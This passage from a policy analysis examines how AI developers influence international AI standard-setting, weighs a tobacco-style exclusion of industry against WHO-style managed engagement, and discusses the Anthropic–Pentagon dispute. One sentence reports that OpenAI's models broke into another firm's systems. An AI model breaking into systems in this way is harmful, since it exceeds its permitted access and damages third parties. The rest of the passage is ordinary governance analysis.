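However, companies had little to oppose in the outcome. The four areas include no duty for developers to test their models or report accidents, even though most non-governmental groups had ranked safety first. Aneja and Gupta complain that participants seldom examined how AI companies contribute to harm. They also question the assumption that more access to AI is always desirable. Developers benefit from that assumption because public spending on computing power and skills creates customers for them. The interests of companies and many developing countries coincide here, so a similar result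 was likely even without lobbying.

### The role of the United States

The United States stayed away when the UN launched the Dialogue in September 2025, but Microsoft and Meta took part, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology policy director, rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI.

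Tanner and colleagues report that the United States took part in the Geneva session at working level. Katie Strickland, a White House adviser, gave a speech on adopting AI, economic growth and protecting liberty. Aneja and Gupta describe the United States as absent, though they add that it may have been merely "peripheral", which is more accurate.

American opposition to UN rules may have made lobbying in Geneva less necessary, because American developers have less reason to argue there against binding rules that Washington will not accept. This does not show that developers persuaded the administration. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) links the administration's position to support for American dominance in technology and to the fear that Russia and China could shape global standards. As in the Council of Europe talks, researchers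 would need records of meetings in Washington to find out whether companies had encouraged that position.

### Influence before there is a text

The co-chairs' summary did not need any government's agreement, so a company could not weaken it by persuading a government to object. Researchers also cannot look for influence by comparing successive drafts of an agreement, as they usually would. At this stage, influence means affecting which subjects get attention, whose evidence officials trust and which ideas seem normal when drafting begins.

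That drafting could begin soon. The Dialogue's second session will take place in New York in May 2027. Its co-chairs must hold talks among governments "to agree on common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance, taking into account the earlier summaries and contributions from other participants. The result will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement on digital cooperation that called for both the panel and the Dialogue.

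The June 2025 draft of the resolution did not require such an agreement, so governments gave the Dialogue a more important task before adopting the final version. A company that helps set the priorities in 2026 could benefit in 2027, because early choices can limit later ones. At Codex, the early choice of general principles ruled out a detailed standard on food labels.

The ICC's wording on legal duties would be useful to track. If the 2027 understandings say that obligations should fall on those "best placed to identify and manage a given risk", that would be fairly strong evidence of influence, unless governments had asked for the same thing before the business statement.

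### Company seats in newer initiatives

In the same week, another UN forum gave companies more than observer status. ITU, which helped run the Dialogue's secretariat, had just launched the AI for Good Global Commission with Rwanda's president and the head of Salesforce. Tanner and colleagues report that it has about 44 members. They include heads of state, leaders of UN agencies, and executives from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia. The commission first met on 8 July, the day after the Dialogue ended, and said its priority was the 2.2 billion people still offline. It gives executives regular contact with the leaders of governments that will negotiate AI safety standards, though it does not write those standards itself.

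Much less is known about industry's place in the World AI Cooperation Organization. China proposed it in 2025, and 29 countries, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The intergovernmental organisation will be based in Shanghai and aims to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair", according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Xinhua does not say whether companies can become observers or join national delegations, and the organisation does not appear to have published any rules on observers or conflicts of interest.

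Britain's proposed Manchester Compact is at an even earlier stage. The UK Prime Minister's Office announced on 30 November 2026 that Britain would seek the agreement during its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies. It would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The government does not appear to have published a draft or rules on how companies may take part. Developers have a direct stake in the provisions on disclosure and independent checks, so Britain would need to settle the rules on participation before asking them for advice on the text.

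## Should AI developers be excluded as tobacco companies are?

Some researchers want governments to treat AI companies more as they treat tobacco companies. In the AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* (2026), a research group in Dublin drew lessons from campaigns against the tobacco, drug and oil industries, and called for binding rules on contact between governments and AI companies. Keeping developers out of meetings altogether would go further. The argument for doing so needs four premises:

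- The industry's interest cannot be reconciled with the aim of the body that writes the standard.
- The body can do without the industry's knowledge.
- The body can enforce the exclusion.
- The gain from exclusion outweighs the cost.

For tobacco, the premises about interest and knowledge are easy to defend. Cigarettes kill people who use them as intended, and any laboratory can buy a packet and analyse the smoke. Enforcing the exclusion is harder, even for tobacco, since Philip Morris, from outside the conference, kept in touch with delegates.

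### Conflicting and shared interests

Tobacco companies earn more when more people smoke, which the treaty aims to prevent. AI developers do not profit from accidents in the same way, and most governments want their citizens to have more access to AI.

The developer's conflict of interest comes mainly from competition. Suppose it could earn an extra $1 billion by skipping some tests and releasing a model three months early. Skipping them adds a one-in-10,000 chance of a disaster that would cost the world $100 trillion, so the expected cost is $10 billion. If the company's owners and staff would bear 1% of that, their share is $100 million. They have a real interest in preventing the disaster, but ten times as much to gain from an early release.

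A binding standard could reduce this conflict, because no developer loses customers by running tests that its rivals must run too. This gives developers a reason to support some safety rules, whereas a cigarette company has little reason to support a treaty meant to shrink its market. But developers have less reason to support rules on harms that fall on other people, such as discrimination, or rules that would expose their own mistakes.

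Developers have also warned about their own technology. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In January 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for "bright red lines" against the use of AI for repression, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). These warnings are evidence that developers' interests are not wholly opposed to safety, but they are weaker evidence of what a company will ask for when a draft rule would delay its next product.

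### How companies lobbied in early 2024

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) bases its account of what companies ask for on 17 interviews about American AI policy, held in January and February 2024. The interviewees were a current and a former congressional staffer, five academics and other researchers, and ten people from civil society, four of them in the EU or UK. The team did not contact anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models.

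| Channel of influence | Interviews that named it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Promoting a company's own safety policy as a model for regulation |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and dinners with officials |
| Influence through academia | 10 | Funding university research |
| Managing information | 9 | Withholding details of training data |
| Status | 7 | Dismissing experts outside industry as out of date |
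| Influence through the media | 7 | Paying for sponsored articles |

These counts show what the interviewees considered important, not how well each channel worked. The interviewer showed them a list of channels before asking which mattered, and the list may have shaped their answers.

Wei and colleagues count industry influence as regulatory capture only if it leads to an outcome against the public interest. Most of the people they interviewed did not think this had happened to American AI policy yet. The interviewees worried mainly that companies would obtain weak rules or none at all, and only three discussed companies using regulation to hold back competitors. Wei and colleagues also note that many companies supported regulation in public but were much less supportive in private.

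One interviewee suggested that large companies may want governments to turn their existing practices into law, because complying would cost them little and competitors would have to catch up. Another said that companies "essentially" set the agenda for regulation by announcing their own safety policies. Three months later, the Seoul commitments for companies included adopting the method that some developers already used.

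The interviews took place before governments enforced any rules on general-purpose AI, and Wei and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to international institutions. Still, the findings and the developers' warnings together suggest that the conflict of interest is serious but partial. It is probably strongest on independent testing, incident reporting and legal liability, where a rule could cost a developer money or expose its failures.

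### What only developers know

A safety standard has to anticipate what unreleased models will do, but nobody outside the developer can buy one. Developers also hold unpublished test results and incident records. For example, the EU learned from a company blog post that OpenAI's models had broken into another firm's systems.

Governments struggle to build this knowledge themselves. In a policy brief for the Canadian research institute Mila, von Knebel notes that regulators have trouble recruiting specialists because private companies pay more. Some risks may be visible only to people close to the development of advanced models. But relying on companies for that knowledge lets them decide what regulators learn.

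In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) sees this dependence as a reason to write fewer laws about particular technologies, since the dominant firms are likely to shape them. Dickinson would rely more on courts applying general principles, such as liability for harm. That approach can compensate victims after an accident, but it is poorly suited to a disaster too large for any company to pay for.

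However, a seat at a meeting does not oblige a company to share what it knows. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 public comments on 40 American regulatory proposals and requests for information about AI. The study used language models to extract the sources each comment cited, then compared comments of equal length. Those from universities, civil society, government bodies and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as those from businesses. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses.

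The study found little evidence that companies gain control of regulators through public comments alone. Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual businesses, so companies may leave the more formal arguments to their associations. Tran and colleagues also note that industry has a large advantage in lobbying, media coverage and congressional testimony.

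The study concludes in its discussion that businesses were the most likely to cite their own research, which is hard to reconcile with its figures. Of the research works that universities cited, 40.3% were their own, compared with 15.6% for businesses. Businesses stand out because 64% of their citations to their own research were to preprints, which are papers that have not been peer reviewed.

Citation counts also can't measure the knowledge that matters most here. A company may describe an unpublished test in its comment without citing anything, or describe it to an official in private and leave no comment. The study covers businesses of every kind, not just AI developers, but it suggests that governments should not expect companies to volunteer good evidence merely because they can take part.

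Public-sector testers with a legal right of access to models would be a more reliable source of information than developers. They could examine a model before its release, read the developer's own results and receive mandatory incident reports. They could then brief every delegation, including those from countries without an AI industry. The EU's new powers to evaluate models are a start, but its evaluation unit is small.

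An intergovernmental body would also need help from the developers' home governments, because it usually cannot order a company to hand over a model. Testers can learn what a model does more easily than what a protection would cost or how long it would take to build. Negotiators would still have to ask developers about cost and build time, though they could do so in writing.

Developers have gaps in their knowledge too. Anthropic could not directly see how the US military used its models, according to the District Court for the Northern District of California. Hospitals, banks or armed forces may be better informed than the company that trained the model when a standard covers how people use AI.

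### Who would count as industry

WHO has to define the tobacco industry broadly to exclude it. The definition in WHO's *Framework on engagement with non-State actors* (2018) covers manufacturers and sellers, their lobbyists and legal advisers, organisations they fund or influence, and organisations with industry members. WHO asks charities, companies, foundations and universities to sign a declaration, and its *Tobacco/Arms Related Disclosure Statement for Non-State Actors* extends the term "industry" to any affiliate.

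A definition this broad would be much harder to apply to AI. Cloud providers sell developers the computing power to train models, and some train models themselves. They have a stake in the rules, but they also know things a standard-setter may need, such as who is buying enough computing power to train an advanced model.

Excluding academics would do the most damage. Many universities cannot afford the computing power for research on large models and depend on companies for it. One interviewee told Wei and colleagues that they had asked a group of researchers at an AI ethics conference, all critical of corporate influence, whether they had ever been affiliated with Google DeepMind, and a large share had. If a body excluded everyone with industry support, it would lose many of the people who could replace the companies' expertise.

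A two-year waiting period between working for a developer and joining a delegation would reduce the risk that a delegate is still loyal to an old employer or hopes to return. It would also keep out some of the few officials who have seen how a developer tests its models. Public testing bodies recruit from the same companies, so a strict rule would make compulsory access harder to carry out.

State-linked firms would be difficult to exclude for a different reason. WHO's framework treats state-owned companies as private if they behave like private companies, so Russia's Sberbank would probably count as industry. But Russia could still send officials who speak for the bank's interests, as governments that own tobacco companies can.

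A narrower rule could cover companies that train models above a certain size, the associations they fund and anyone currently on their payroll. This would be easier to enforce, but companies would lobby over where to set the limit. An interviewee told Wei and colleagues that companies had already tried to raise the computing-power threshold in the EU's AI Act, so that fewer models would count as advanced. The rule would also miss front groups whose funding is secret.

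### When a developer opposes its own government

If developers were excluded, they would have to rely on their home governments to speak for them. A 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows that a government may be unwilling to do so.

Anthropic had supplied models to American defence and intelligence agencies since 2024. In late 2025 the Pentagon asked it to allow "all lawful uses" of its models. The company agreed to drop most of its restrictions but refused to permit lethal autonomous warfare or the mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that its models were not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not account for what AI could do in mass surveillance.

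On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, Hegseth said, the Pentagon would either label the company a supply-chain risk or use emergency powers to force it to provide its models without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

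Two courts have since reached different conclusions about designations made under separate laws. In August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it. In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority held that the Pentagon had enough evidence to conclude that the restrictions and the contract dispute could make Anthropic's model unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The dissenting judge wrote that the law did not treat a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk. Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, and the case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic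 PBC v. United States Department of War*.

If governments were negotiating limits on autonomous weapons, the American delegation would probably not present Anthropic's view. Excluding the company could remove a voice for stricter rules while leaving in place a government that had opposed them. The designers of the tobacco firewall did not have to worry much about this, because the governments involved had already agreed to reduce smoking. But governments that write AI standards are also major customers for AI, and some want to use it in ways a safety standard might restrict.

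The home-government route may still be open to AI developers despite the dispute. Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised its concerns, so a competitor might have found the same officials more receptive. Anthropic itself was still discussing work on a new model with the government in August. The two could also agree on other subjects, such as opposing an expensive reporting rule. Researchers looking for evidence of this route should therefore compare each company's position with its government's on each clause.

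### Managing companies instead of excluding them

The World Health Assembly's *Framework of engagement with non-State actors* (2016) bars WHO from engaging with the tobacco and arms industries but lets it work with other companies after checking their interests and weighing the risks. WHO must exercise "particular caution" with companies whose activities harm health and conflict with its policies.

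Several rules limit what these companies can do:

- They may give evidence and attend consultations, but they cannot take part in WHO's decisions.
- WHO may not use their money to write policies or standards, and it does not accept staff on loan from them.
- International business associations can obtain "official relations", which let them attend and speak at meetings of WHO's governing bodies without a vote. WHO's Executive Board reviews this status every three years.
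- Associations must declare the affiliations of the people they send, and WHO publishes basic information about each organisation it works with.

WHO treats gathering information as part of setting a standard, so its safeguards against undue influence apply before drafting begins. In a health emergency, its director-general can relax some procedures to work with companies quickly. An AI body would need a similar exception, since a developer may be the only organisation that can explain or stop a failure in its own model.

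The framework leaves WHO's officials a lot of discretion. It defines a conflict of interest as a situation in which an outside interest could unduly influence WHO's work, or could reasonably appear to. G2H2, a Geneva network of health campaign groups, was therefore not quite right to complain that the text does not set out what counts as a conflict outside tobacco and arms. But the framework does not specify when a conflict is serious enough to exclude a company. A soft-drink manufacturer and a maker of hospital beds can both take part, though WHO applies different amounts of caution to each.

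The framework also does not govern Codex meetings, which follow their own rules even though WHO is one of Codex's parent organisations. A food company that WHO would exclude from work on its own standards can therefore still help draft standards at Codex. If governments adopted a strict framework for AI at one UN body, companies would have a reason to favour another body.

For AI, the most useful part of the framework may be its rule on hearings. Participants present evidence and answer questions but do not debate. WHO should invite all interested organisations on the same basis and publish what they say where possible. A body writing a standard on testing before release could use this procedure in four steps:

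1. Governments publish the questions they need answered, such as how long a test for biological risks takes.
2. Developers, independent testers and critics submit written evidence and answer questions at a public hearing.
3. Government delegates write the draft without company employees in the drafting group or on delegations.
4. The body publishes the draft, invites written comments from everyone, and explains which technical objections it accepted.

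This would give observers time to respond to the text, unlike the Council of Europe's states-only drafting. It would also avoid private workshops like those held for the EU code.

A hearing before drafting also has a weakness. One interviewee told Wei and colleagues that the period before a proposal exists may be the most important, because it determines how people understand the problem. If developers speak first, delegates may start from the companies' methods without noticing the alternatives. Governments can reduce this risk, but not remove it, by writing the questions themselves and hearing independent testers at the same session.

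### The case for full participation

Supporters of full participation can reply that negotiators do not always know what to ask. A delegate may change "before release" to "before deployment" without realising that a company can use a model internally for months before releasing it. An engineer in the room could point this out immediately. Under the hearing procedure, the mistake might not be caught until the comment period, after governments have bargained over the sentence.

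Letting companies participate fully could also help countries that have no large AI developers. American and Chinese officials can consult companies at home before a meeting, whatever its rules. A delegation from a smaller country may have no chance to question them except at the meeting. Excluding companies would therefore increase the advantage of governments that are already better informed.

Developers disagree with one another, too. If several attend and one claims that a test is impossible, a company that already runs the test may correct it, since it has little reason to let a rival avoid the test. Observer seats also make some of the developers' lobbying visible. Companies that helped write a standard may be more willing to follow it, which matters if the standard is voluntary.

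These are good reasons to let developers speak and be questioned in public, but weaker reasons to let them help write the text. A drafting group can send a disputed sentence to outside engineers overnight and publish their answers, which would catch many errors without giving a company a continuous role. Smaller delegations would benefit as much from a public hearing as from developers having a seat in the drafting group, if they can afford to attend. An open seat also does not replace private lobbying, since food companies at Codex used both.

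### Whether exclusion is worth the cost

The benefit of a complete ban depends on what governments would do otherwise. A ban would remove a lot of access if the alternative were the open access that Codex gives industry observers, but much less if it were public hearings followed by closed drafting. In the second case, companies would mainly lose the chance to speak publicly, and the tobacco treaty's record offers little evidence that taking this away as well changes the text.

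Excluding developers would also do more harm in AI than in tobacco. Governments would lose information they cannot yet get elsewhere, and a broad ban would exclude some of the independent experts they would need to replace it. On present evidence, a complete ban on developers is therefore hard to justify. Keeping their employees out of drafting groups and delegations is easier to defend, because governments would lose less knowledge and the restriction would apply where companies can change the wording. No intergovernmental body has tested this arrangement on an AI safety standard, so its effect on the text is uncertain.

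Better public testing would strengthen the case for a ban by making developers' evidence easier to replace. Proof that developers had organised deception, as tobacco companies did, would also strengthen it. No intergovernmental body has held an inquiry into AI developers comparable to WHO's tobacco inquiry of 2000. If such an inquiry found that companies had hidden dangerous test results from the governments writing a standard, even the evidence they gave at a public hearing would be much less credible.
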